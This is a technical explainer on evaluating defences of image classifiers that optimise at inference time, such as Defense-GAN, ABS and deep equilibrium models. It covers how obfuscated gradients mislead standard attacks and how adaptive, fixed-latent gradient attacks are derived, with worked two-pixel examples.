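# Adaptive attacks on defences that optimise at inference time

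## What these defences are and why standard attacks misjudge them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Most of the research concerns neural networks that label photographs, and the alteration to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences since the problem became widely known in 2013, and other researchers have broken a large share of them.

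An *inference-time optimisation defence* runs an iterative optimisation on each test input, or on a batch of them, before it predicts. It may clean the image step by step, adjust the classifier itself, or search for the latent code (a short list of numbers from which a generative model can produce an image) that best reproduces the image. The same classifier with the optimisation switched off is the *static model*. These defences often score highly against standard attacks, but the scores are only as reliable as the attacks, which depend on gradients that test-time optimisation tends to spoil.

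### What an attack measures

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example for an image x as a second image x′ that is close to x under some chosen distance but receives a label other than the true one. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change to any colour channel of any pixel. Each channel holds a whole number from 0 to 255, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker may therefore change every channel of every pixel at once, each by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

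The budget is one part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Inference-time optimisation defences mostly claim robustness against a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and how the defence works. If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues add that a threat model should not artificially limit computing effort, which matters a good deal for slow defences. If two defences are equally easy to fool, but attacking one takes ten seconds per image and attacking the other takes one second, the slower one is no more robust.

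Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Ideally, the attack would use the worst perturbation within the budget for every image, but for most large networks nobody can find that perturbation with certainty. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that any attack used in practice therefore gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

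The bound can be loose. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one CIFAR-10 network in several ways, each with a budget of 8 levels. The network labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under an attack that takes a single large step, 50.0% under one that takes seven smaller steps, and 45.8% under one that takes twenty. The network was the same each time, so a developer who stopped at the first attack would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

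### One step on an ordinary network

The multi-step attack in that comparison is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y) ) )

Here f is the network, y the true label, α the step size, and L a loss that is large when the network is wrong. A forward pass turns the current image x_t into class scores and a loss. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back to the image, to find the rate at which the loss would rise with each colour channel. The attack keeps only the sign of each rate and moves each channel by α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any channel that has left its permitted range back to the edge. If the random start puts the earlier red value of 120 at 125, and the loss keeps rising with red, steps of 2 levels take it to 127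 and then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. Each step updates all 3,072 channels of a CIFAR-10 image at once.

Mądry and colleagues had a reason to trust this procedure. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But they ran those experiments on ordinary networks, for which backpropagation returns the derivative of the function that makes the prediction. When the derivative is wrong, tightly clustered losses are not good evidence that the attack is strong.

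PGD can also fail on ordinary networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to the fixed step size and the usual loss. Their version, APGD, sets the step size automatically. It starts at 2ε and checks whether to halve it at set checkpoints, which are steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a 100-step run. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

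The trouble with the usual loss, cross-entropy, is that its gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the true class approaches 1, and limited numerical precision then turns "nearly zero" into zero. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant leaves every decision as it was and wipes out the gradient. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With class scores s, where s_(1) is the largest and s_(3) the third largest, it reads:

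DLR = −( s_y − max_{i≠y} s_i ) / ( s_(1) − s_(3) )

The denominator in the DLR loss cancels any rescaling of the logits. The choice of loss can determine whether an attack succeeds. One published CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, but 0.00% under APGD with a variant of DLR that steers towards chosen wrong classes.

AutoAttack is a suite that runs both of these APGD attacks and two others. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes using only the output scores. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 of them, the drop exceeded ten points. AutoAttack is still commonly used. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause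 training data privacy* (2026) uses it to compare models on 1,024 images. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, and three of its four attacks follow gradients.

### A classifier that searches before it answers

Defense-GAN, a defence from 2018, adds a generative network G to an ordinary classifier. G turns a latent code z into a picture of a handwritten digit. Given an input x, the defence uses gradient descent to search for the code z*(x) whose picture is closest to x, then passes that picture to the classifier in place of x. The hope is that G can produce digits but not the attacker's perturbation. The search for z*(x) is the *inner optimisation*, and the attacker's search for a perturbation is the outer one.

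Other designs differ in what they optimise. Croce and colleagues sort them into input purification, which changes the image before a fixed classifier receives it, and model adaptation, which changes the classifier's parameters or internal activations. The nine defences they tested took 2 to 518 times as long as the static model to classify an image.

A PGD step on Defense-GAN starts normally. The forward pass runs the search, and the classifier's scores give a loss. Backpropagation then goes back through the classifier to the reconstructed picture, and through G to the code z*(x) that the search found. To continue to the input, it needs the derivative of z*(x) with respect to x, which describes how the best code would shift if one pixel changed. The software has a formula for this derivative in an ordinary network layer, but z*(x) has no closed form and is only available as the output of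 the search. If the defence's implementation passes on that output without a record of how it was computed, the software treats it as a constant. In Defense-GAN the input affects the prediction only through the code, so the attacker receives a gradient of exactly zero. In a defence where x also enters the prediction directly, the result can be worse for the evaluator, because the gradient looks normal but may point the wrong way.

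The attacker can instead keep the history and backpropagate through every step of the search, but often some of those steps have no useful derivative. Many purifying defences run PGD to lower a loss of their own, so each of their steps takes a sign and applies a projection. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, and clipping is flat beyond its limits. The derivative is zero wherever a function is flat, so the backward pass doesn't capture how the steps would have differed for a slightly different image.

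Even if the search is smooth, a long one can make the gradient vanish or explode, because the chain rule multiplies one matrix of derivatives per step. If each step shrinks the gradient to 0.9 of its size, about 0.00003 of it is left after a hundred steps. If each step enlarges it by a tenth, it grows to nearly 14,000 times its original size. Some searches also start from a random code or add noise to the image first, so two runs on the same input end in different places and return different gradients, and a perturbation that fools one run may fail on the next.

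Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for such failures, where the design of the defence leaves gradient descent with no useful gradient to follow even though adversarial examples exist. They distinguish three kinds.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, because of non-differentiable operations or numerical instability. In an inner optimisation they come from projections, sign steps and results that the code has cut off from the input.
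- **Stochastic gradients** vary with randomness at test time. Random starting points and added noise produce them.
- **Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence evaluates a network many times over and feeds each output into the next evaluation. A long inner optimisation has just this structure.

One defence can suffer from all three problems. The proposed remedies are to replace the troublesome part with a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass (BPDA), to average gradients over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EoT), and to change variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

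To find out how common the effect was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

Two of the seven defences searched at test time. PixelDefend slightly changes an image to make it more probable under a generative model. Its developers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 9% by approximating the gradient. Their best attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only 45% of the time, but some of this robustness came from errors in the defence's search. The attack used adversarial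 images that the generator could produce, which a perfect search would have returned unchanged. The actual search altered some of them enough to make the attack fail.

### The advantage of moving last

The high scores may instead reflect real robustness. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence called dent, which adapts a model's normalisation layers and a blur on the input, batch by batch, to make the predictions more confident. Dent updates after the attacker submits a perturbation and before the model predicts, so the attacker has only what the paper calls a "stale" gradient, from the model before the update. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model (a model trained on attacked images), dent raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 74.7%, and a variant that adapts to each image separately raised it to 82.3%. Wang and colleagues deny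 that this is gradient obfuscation. They argue that the update adds no non-differentiable operation, is deterministic given the input, the model and earlier updates, and helps even when it consists of a single step.

An attacker can also use the second of those arguments. If the input and the weights determine the update, a white-box attacker can compute it in advance. Write θ for the weights and Δ(x) for the change that the defence makes to them on input x. The deployed system computes f(x; θ + Δ(x)), which is a fixed function of x that already includes the update. The attacker can try a perturbation on a private copy, let the copy adapt, check the resulting prediction, and revise the perturbation until that prediction is wrong. The gradient is stale only if the attacker leaves Δ out of the differentiation. Random updates make the attack require more computation but don't prevent it, since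 the attacker can look for a perturbation that works on most draws. However, the attacker may not know the other images in the batch, which also affect dent's update, so the threat model has to specify whether the attacker knows them.

Moving last helps the defence less than it might, because the defence usually has less information than the attacker. The attacker knows the true label, which the update cannot use. Making predictions more confident favours whichever class is already ahead, so on an image that has crossed into the wrong class, the update may entrench the mistake. It might also return some images to the correct class, in which case dent would add real robustness. An attack that ignores the update cannot distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues designed two attacks specifically against dent, but neither follows a gradient through the update. One optimises the perturbation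 against the unadapted weights, and the other mixes clean and adversarial images in a batch.

An *adaptive attack* is designed with full knowledge of the defence it tests. Athalye and colleagues stipulate that the attacker builds it after the developers have completely specified the defence, so a revised defence needs a new attack. An evaluation described as adaptive can still overestimate a defence's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own tuning.

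### Why the standard benchmark excludes them

That conclusion makes it harder to rank defences. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and restricts which models may enter. In 2022, Croce and colleagues wrote that it excluded models with zero gradients with respect to the input, randomised models, and models that optimise during inference. The *RobustBench* software page by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues still listed the same three restrictions in 2026. The stated reason is that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness, except where they have provable guarantees. The maintainers welcome adaptive evaluations of the models they list.

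It is not always clear whether a defence breaks the rule. Scores on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 range from 73.71% for the best model to 0.00% for one with ordinary training. The model in seventeenth place, at 64.20%, has a neural ODE block, a layer whose output comes from a numerical equation solver. A solver is arguably not an optimisation loop, so the entry may comply with the wording of the rule, but Croce and colleagues counted this defence among their nine. They tested a version built on a different robust classifier, for which its developers had reported 57.76%. Under perturbations computed on the static model, its accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the static model alone.

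## Writing the defence down and deciding which gradient is needed

The maintainers of a leaderboard have to decide whether an equation solver counts as an optimisation loop. An attacker can skip that question and ask how the input reaches the class scores, because the route determines which derivative the attack needs. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, wrote several defences in one nested form, which also fits most of the others:

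F(x) = h( z*(x); x ), where z*(x) is the z that minimises g(z; x)

The inner objective g is the quantity that the defence minimises for a given input x. The variable z is whatever the search adjusts, such as a latent code, a cleaned image or a set of weights. The read-out h turns the result of the search into class scores. By the chain rule, the total derivative has two terms:

dF/dx = ∂h/∂x + (∂h/∂z) · (dz*/dx)

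The first term is the direct effect of changing a pixel with z held fixed. The second is the effect through the search, where changing the pixel shifts z*, which in turn changes the scores. Only dz*/dx is hard to compute. In some defences one of the two terms is zero, and finding that out before writing any attack code saves a lot of work.

For input purification, z is the cleaned image. For model adaptation, z is the adapted weights or activations, and x then passes through the adapted network, so both terms usually matter. Croce and colleagues also list four building blocks: an iterative algorithm, used by all nine defences in their study; an auxiliary network besides the classifier, used by seven; random numbers, used by three; and additional images, used by one. An evaluator can use these blocks to anticipate complications, but neither the blocks nor the two categories determine which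 gradient is needed. For example, one input purification defence takes a single gradient step and another takes forty.

### A model with two pixels

A model small enough to solve by hand makes the differences easier to see. The input is x = (1, 0.6). Class A can reconstruct only images of the form (z, 0), and class B only images of the form (0, z). Each class has its own search, which minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of 0.25z²:

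g_A(z; x) = (x₁ − z)² + x₂² + 0.25z²

g_B(z; x) = x₁² + (x₂ − z)² + 0.25z²

The model predicts the class with the smaller loss. For class A, the slope is zero where 2.5z = 2x₁, so z = 0.8 and the loss is 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.56. For class B, z = 0.48 and the loss is 1.072, so the model predicts A.

For any other input, the smallest losses are 0.2x₁² + x₂² for A and x₁² + 0.2x₂² for B. If both pixel values are positive, the answer changes to B when the second pixel exceeds the first. An attacker who may change each pixel by slightly more than 0.2 can always succeed here, so an attack that fails with that budget is flawed.

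### Scores that are the optimal values

The two-pixel model is a miniature of analysis by synthesis (ABS), a classifier for handwritten digits that Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. They trained one variational autoencoder per digit. An autoencoder of this kind has an encoder, which guesses a latent code from an image, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. An attacker can fool an encoder like any other network, so ABS uses the encoders only in training. At test time it tries 8,000 random codes for each digit, takes the best one and improves it with 50 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Leaving out constants, the loss for class c is

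g_c(z; x) = ‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) + ½‖z‖²

where G_c is the decoder for that digit and σ² a noise variance. (Setting σ² to 0.25 and multiplying by 0.5 gives the loss of the two-pixel model.) ABS turns the smallest losses into probabilities much as an ordinary classifier does with its scores. It also adds a small constant to each class, so that an image no decoder can explain gets nearly equal probabilities for all ten digits.

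The read-out thus depends on z only through the values of the inner objectives. When each g_c is at a minimum, its slope with respect to z is zero, so ∂h/∂z is also zero and the second term of the derivative disappears. The attacker then needs only the fixed-latent gradient, which is computed with z* held constant. If the search has reached a minimum, this gradient is about as easy to compute as an ordinary network's, although Schott and colleagues wrote that the structure of ABS "prevents the computation of gradients".

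Two very different codes may explain an image equally well, and a tiny change in the image can then make the search switch from one to the other. This does little harm in ABS because the two codes have the same loss at the switch, so the smallest loss has a kink there but no jump.

### Scores that depend on the minimiser

Defense-GAN also searches for a code, but it classifies the resulting picture instead of comparing losses. The search typically takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018). In the nested form, the inner objective is the squared reconstruction error ‖G(z) − x‖² and the read-out is C(G(z*)), where C is the classifier.

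The read-out depends on x only through z*, so the direct term is zero and the whole derivative comes from the search. The attacker can't ignore the search term just because z* minimises the reconstruction error, since C's scores can still change steeply with z at that point. The attacker therefore needs dz*/dx or a usable approximation. Implicit differentiation is one way to get it, using the condition that the inner gradient is zero at the minimum. Ties between codes are also more serious than in ABS, because the two codes may produce pictures of different digits. The picture that reaches the classifier can then change abruptly, and no derivative at the original image reveals this.

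A defence can belong here without a second classifier. Chen and colleagues give the example of MoG-VAE, which finds z* by minimising the same reconstruction error and then checks which of several Gaussian clusters, one per class, z* most likely came from. Its scores depend on z*, so the attacker again needs to know how z* changes with the input.

Many purifiers have the same structure, with a cleaned image in place of the code. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) searches a small ball around the input for an image that a denoising network reconstructs well after noise is added. In its formula, the input only sets the centre of the ball. If the best image lies strictly inside the ball, a slight change to the input moves the ball but not the minimum, so dz*/dx is zero. If the best image lies on the edge, it generally moves with the ball. The zero derivative applies to the ideal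 minimum, and the finite search that a computer runs may still end somewhere slightly different.

### Searches that stop after a few steps

The deployed defence runs T steps from a given start and passes on z_T, which may be far from any minimum. The attacker has to defeat this T-step procedure, not the formula with z*.

The two-pixel model shows how much the distinction can matter. Suppose the search for class A starts at z = 0 and takes two gradient steps with a step size of 0.1. It moves to 0.2 and then to 0.35, where the loss is 0.813. Two steps of the same search for class B give a loss of 1.163, so the answer is still A. The derivative of class A's loss with respect to the first pixel has two parts. The direct term is 2(1 − 0.35) = 1.3. The inner slope at z = 0.35 is −1.125 and z₂ moves by 0.35 per unit of x₁, so the search contributes −1.125 × 0.35 = −0.394. The correct total is 0.906.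 Holding z fixed would give 1.3, and the formula for the ideal minimum would give 0.4.

Stopping the search early can also help a defence work. Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on adversarial digits computed on a separate model. Accuracy rose from about 80% with 25 search steps to 93.3% with 400, then fell to 90.8% with 1,600, although accuracy on clean digits was still rising. They attribute the fall to the longer search reproducing some of the adversarial noise. An evaluator who replaced the deployed search with a perfect one would be testing a different and possibly weaker defence.

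If the defence has few steps and each has a useful derivative, the attacker's best option is to backpropagate through it as through a somewhat deeper network. Croce and colleagues did this to two defences. The first used an auxiliary network to move each image one step towards a cleaner version. They changed its code to let gradients flow through that step and measured a robust accuracy of 12.6%, compared with the 65.07% its developers had reported. The second added noise to the image and then made ten updates, each using the output of a denoising network. Its developers had approximated this whole process by the identity function on the backward pass and reported 69.71%. Ordinary backpropagation, averaged over the random noise, reduced this to 33.7%.

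Newer purifiers can look like minimisations and still need this treatment. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. In each round, the purifier adds noise to the current image at two or three strengths, denoises each copy, combines the results into a target and moves the image towards it. In the basic version, the input x is used only as the starting image, so the inner objective does not contain x and its mixed derivative in z and x is zero. Implicit differentiation would therefore return a zero gradient, although the purified image depends on the input.

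An attacker who reuses the code can also get the wrong gradient. TARO treats the target as a constant while it computes each update, which saves computation and doesn't harm the defence. But the target depends on the current image. If an attacker keeps the instruction that holds the target constant, and the update is a plain gradient step of size η, each round's derivative is the identity multiplied by 1 − 2η, which omits the denoising network. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that attacks which drop the inner loop, or fail to track gradients through it, may test "an easier surrogate defense".

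### Equilibrium and neural-ODE layers

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer f repeatedly until its output stops changing, so that z* = f(z*; x), and classifies from z*. This layer has no objective to minimise, but the nested form still applies, with the equation in place of the minimisation. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives a linear system for dz*/dx, which the usual software solves without using the steps the solver took to reach z*.

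This gradient is exact only if the equation holds. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, tested an adversarially trained model whose solver took eight forward steps. The relative gap between z and f(z; x) was still above 0.75 at every step, so the solver was not close to an equilibrium. PGD with the supposedly exact gradient raised the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.24% on clean images to 79.97%. A gradient from backpropagating through a few further applications of the layer reduced accuracy to 37.07%, and the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 5.95%.

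The remedy depends on the model. A version trained with the second kind of gradient reached a relative gap of 0.04 within the same eight steps, so the equilibrium formula is much better justified for that version. The evaluator can measure this gap before choosing a gradient. For a defence that minimises an objective, the evaluator can check the size of the inner gradient at z_T instead. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that earlier robustness studies of equilibrium models relied on inexact gradients, which raised concerns about obfuscation.

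A neural-ODE layer, which solves a differential equation numerically, has a similar problem. The adjoint method computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards. This saves memory, but the result may not match the derivative of the steps the forward solver took. *NADD* (2026), a paper on diffusion purifiers, cites earlier evidence that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy. Backpropagating through the solver's actual steps is safer if there is enough memory.

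### What to settle before computing anything

The attacker's knowledge comes first because it determines whether any of these gradients are available. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents the SAFER defence and tests it mainly with perturbations computed on a separate model, without differentiating through the defence. The paper limits its robustness claim to that setting and calls a fully adaptive attacker an open challenge. That claim is legitimate, but the resulting accuracy is not comparable with accuracy under a white-box attack.

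For a randomised defence, the evaluator also has to say whether the attacker knows the seed. Croce and colleagues sometimes fix the seed to measure how much randomness contributes. For a forty-step purifier, robust accuracy was 58.4% with fresh random numbers and 56.4% with fixed ones, so randomness accounted for little of the robustness. Samangouei and colleagues gave their attacker the random starting codes and found that withholding them changed little. This is weak evidence because their attacks on digits barely worked even with the codes. Hoang and colleagues fix the noise in PurSAMERE once and assume that the attacker knows it, which removes the need to average over draws. Their result applies to a deployment that keeps the same noise, and a version that drew new noise for every image would need its own test.

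Some defences process a whole batch together, and the evaluator must specify whether the attacker controls one image or all of them.

The time needed for one prediction limits how many steps the attack can take. One purifier in the study by Croce and colleagues takes five steps at each of eleven search radii, with two forward and backward passes per step, so it makes 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification. Defense-GAN, with its usual settings, took about 0.68 seconds per digit on a single graphics card. At that speed, a 100-step attack on 1,000 images would spend about 19 hours on the searches alone if it needed one search per step, as the attack by Chen and colleagues does. The gradient-free method they compared it with needs 50 searches per step, which would take about 39 days.

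An attacker can save time by computing perturbations on a faster version of the defence. Croce and colleagues computed perturbations for one 20-step purifier on a 5-step copy, then measured accuracy by running the resulting images through all 20 steps.

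## Taking the gradient at the optimal latent variables and leaving the search out

Attacking a classifier that searches for latent variables takes the least computation when the attacker runs the search, holds its result constant and differentiates only the remaining computation. The resulting gradient is exactly zero for Defense-GAN, but it is the exact gradient for ABS and any other classifier whose scores are the optimal values of its inner objectives, provided that the search has reached the optimum.

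### Why the search term vanishes

Let g*(x) be the smallest value of g(z; x) over all z, reached at z*. The gradient of g with respect to z is zero at this minimum, so the search term in the chain rule is also zero, however strongly z* depends on the image. Only the gradient of g with z held fixed at z* remains. Economists call this result the envelope theorem.

A different argument reaches the same result without needing dz*/dx to exist. Change the image from x to x + δ and keep the old code. The search could still choose that code, so the new minimum can't be larger than the old code's loss:

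g*(x + δ) ≤ g(z*(x); x + δ)

As functions of δ, the right side is never below the left, and the two are equal at δ = 0. If both are smooth there, they must have the same slope, because otherwise they would cross. The slope of the right side is the fixed-latent gradient.

In the two-pixel model, class A's search ends at z = 0.8. With z fixed at this value, the loss (x₁ − z)² + x₂² + 0.25z² has derivatives 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4 for the first pixel and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for the second. Differentiating the formula for the minimum loss, 0.2x₁² + x₂², gives the same values. The best z changes by 0.8 per unit of x₁, but to first order this change doesn't affect the loss.

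The theorem applies only to the whole inner objective, which is the reconstruction error plus the penalty. At the optimum, class A's reconstruction error is 0.04x₁² + x₂², with a slope of 0.08 in the first pixel, and the penalty adds 0.32, for a total of 0.4. An evaluator who freezes the code and differentiates only the reconstruction error also gets 0.4, which is correct for the sum but five times too large for the reconstruction error. The theorem therefore does not cover a classifier that searches with a penalty and then compares classes without it.

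The argument assumes that the search has converged, that g is smooth, and that the minimum is locally unique. It also assumes that the set of allowed codes does not change with the image. If the search is confined to a ball around x, for example, the old code may lie outside the new ball, in which case the inequality above no longer holds.

Danskin's theorem covers cases where several codes are equally good. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) extends a well-known version of the envelope theorem from one dimension to many and explains how the envelope theorem differs from Danskin's. Danskin's assumptions don't guarantee that the optimal value has a gradient, so in general his theorem gives only directional derivatives, the rates of change along a chosen direction.

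The minimum does not have to be global. In adversarial training, PGD finds only local maxima of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues applied Danskin's theorem to a smaller set of perturbations around the maximum that PGD had found. The same reasoning works for a search over codes. If the search ends in the same basin for every nearby image, the deployed score is the minimum value within that basin, and the fixed-latent gradient is exact for that score even if a lower minimum exists elsewhere.

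### The gradient that ABS was supposed to lack

In ABS, only the reconstruction term of the loss contains the image. Write ℓ_c(x) for the log-likelihood bound of class c at its best code, which is the smallest inner loss with the sign reversed and a constant added. Its gradient is

∇ₓ ℓ_c = ( G_c(z*_c) − x ) / σ²

This gradient is the class's best reconstruction minus the image, divided by the noise variance. Once the search has produced the reconstruction, the attacker can compute the gradient with one subtraction per pixel, without backpropagating through the search or the decoder.

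Schott and colleagues thought such gradients were out of reach and worried that this might give the model "an unfair advantage". Naive automatic differentiation can't compute them, because software has no useful derivative for picking the best of many random codes, but the function that ABS computes does have gradients that can be calculated. Because they were thought to be out of reach, the published results contain no figure for any ordinary gradient attack on ABS. Schott and colleagues instead estimated the gradients numerically, changing one pixel at a time. For a digit of 28 × 28 pixels, that takes at least 785 evaluations of the classifier per gradient, each with ten searches, whereas the formula takes one evaluation.

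The missing gradient appears in the same paper, in a proof. Schott and colleagues derive a lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to change a label, and to do so they keep the clean image's code while the image moves. For ABS, this gives

ℓ_y(x + δ) ≥ ℓ_y(x) + δ · ( G_y(z*_y) − x ) / σ² − ‖δ‖² / (2σ²)

The factor that multiplies δ in the middle term is the fixed-latent gradient.

An attacker should take the gradient of the bounds, not of the probabilities that ABS reports. Those probabilities are proportional to exp(αℓ_c) + η, where ℓ_c is the bound for class c, α is a learned scale, and η is a small constant that makes the probabilities nearly uniform for unusual images. If no class explains an image well, η is much larger than every exponential. The probabilities then barely change with the image, so cross-entropy has almost no gradient, although the bounds still have useful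 ones. The predicted label depends only on which bound is largest, so the attacker loses nothing by working with differences between bounds.

A variant called Binary ABS multiplies each class's bound by a learned factor between 0.96 and 1.06, which the attacker has to include in the difference. It also rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the search. Rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the attacker needs a differentiable stand-in for that step, though not for the search.

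### An attack on the margin between classes

Let y be the true class, and let the margin be the smallest loss of any wrong class minus the loss of class y. The classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Run the defence's search on the current image for every class, and keep each class's best code and loss.
2. If a wrong class has a smaller loss than y, stop, and check the image with a fresh run of the complete defence.
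3. Otherwise, pick the wrong class k with the smallest loss.
4. Freeze z_y and z_k, and compute the gradient of g_k − g_y with respect to the image. For ABS this is ( G_y(z_y) − G_k(z_k) ) / σ².
5. Move the image against this gradient, project it back into the budget, and return to step 1.

The image cancels out of the gradient in step 4, so each update adds a small multiple of the wrong class's reconstruction and subtracts the same multiple of the true class's. If the perturbation is limited in the maximum norm, the attacker uses the sign of the gradient, as in ordinary PGD.

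An attacker can save time by searching once and reusing the same codes for many steps, but the loss calculated with those codes is only an upper bound on the loss that a new search would find. This is harmless for the wrong class, because the attacker wants that loss to be low and the actual loss is at most the calculated one. But the attacker wants the loss for the true class to be high, and a new search may lower it again.

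In the two-pixel model, the gradient of the margin at (1, 0.6) is (1.6, −0.96). If the attacker moves straight against it and never searches again, the calculated losses for classes A and B meet at about (0.765, 0.741), a Euclidean distance of 0.274 from the start. The attack has not succeeded there, because the nearest point of the boundary is 0.283 away. A new search gives a loss of 0.666 for class A and 0.695 for class B, so the model still predicts A. If the attacker searches again after every small step, the image reaches the boundary at (0.775, 0.775), a distance of 0.285, which is within one percent of the minimum.

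Each step takes about as much computation as one prediction, and the attack doesn't need to store the history of the search. An attacker can shorten later searches by starting them from the previous codes and a few random ones. But a shortened search may miss a better code for the true class, so the attacker can confirm a success only by running the complete defence.

### Latent descent moves on one class alone

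Schott and colleagues did design an attack specifically for ABS, which they called latent descent. At each step it infers a code for every class, finds the most likely wrong class k and moves the image one percent of the way towards that class's reconstruction:

x ← (1 − ε)x + ε G_k(z_k), with ε = 0.01

When the label changes, the attack runs a ten-step binary search within the last move to locate more precisely where the label changes. It then runs another binary search on the straight line between the result and the original image to look for a smaller perturbation.

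The update equals x + ε( G_k(z_k) − x ). At the best code for class k, this is a gradient step of size εσ² that lowers the loss of class k. Latent descent already uses the fixed-latent gradient, but only for the wrong class, so it leaves out the half of the margin gradient that would move the image away from its true class.

In the two-pixel model, class B's reconstruction of (1, 0.6) is (0, 0.48), so latent descent lowers both pixels, but the most efficient attack lowers the first and raises the second. With small steps, latent descent reaches the boundary at about (0.528, 0.528), which is 0.477 from the original image, compared with 0.285 for the full margin gradient. The final binary search can't shorten this perturbation, because the line from the original image to that point doesn't meet the boundary any earlier.

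An evaluator who adapted latent descent to the maximum norm by taking signs would fare worse. Both pixels would fall by the same amount, so the gap between them would stay at 0.4. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the attack would end at (0.7, 0.3), which the model still assigns to class A, even though a budget slightly above 0.2 is enough to change the class.

The two attacks probably differ less on real digits than in the two-pixel model. Latent descent moves along G_k − x and the margin attack along G_k − G_y, and these directions coincide if the true class reconstructs the image perfectly. Class A in the two-pixel model can't reproduce the second pixel, but a trained ABS decoder should reproduce a clean digit of its own class fairly well. The two attacks should therefore start in similar directions and diverge as the image moves away from what that decoder can produce.

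Chen and colleagues compared their inversion attack, which differentiates through part of the search, with latent descent, the existing attack on ABS. Their attack fooled ABS with smaller perturbations. They suggest that latent descent is limited by the assumption that the adversarial image lies close to one the decoder can generate. Their general formula includes the search term for every defence they consider, and they don't mention that for ABS it vanishes at convergence. If the searches had converged, the advantage must have come from something other than that term.

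There are several possible explanations. The inversion attack also tries a second starting image, which the generator can produce exactly, and keeps the better result. Chen and colleagues write that they gave both attacks the same objective, which includes the margin, but they don't explain how they combined that objective with latent descent's update. A fixed-latent attack on the full margin, with the same starting images, would have isolated the contribution of the search term.

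### When two codes tie

At a tie between codes, the smallest loss has a kink and no single gradient. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) states Danskin's theorem for this case. Along a direction d, the minimum changes at the rate

min over all tied codes z of d · ∇ₓ g(z; x)

Ties affect the two halves of the margin differently. The attacker can lower a wrong class's loss using any of the tied codes, because if one code's loss falls, the minimum falls at least as fast. Raising the true class's loss is harder because the minimum rises only if the losses of all the tied codes rise.

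Suppose the true class can produce only two images, (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the current image is (0.5, 0.25). Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.3125. Freezing the first gives the gradient (1, 0.5). A step of one tenth of this gradient leads to (0.6, 0.3), which is closer to the second reconstruction, so the class's loss falls to 0.25 although the attacker meant to raise it. Freezing the second would fail in the same way. The average of the two gradients is (0, 0.5), and a step of one tenth of it leads to (0.5, 0.3), where the loss rises to 0.34.

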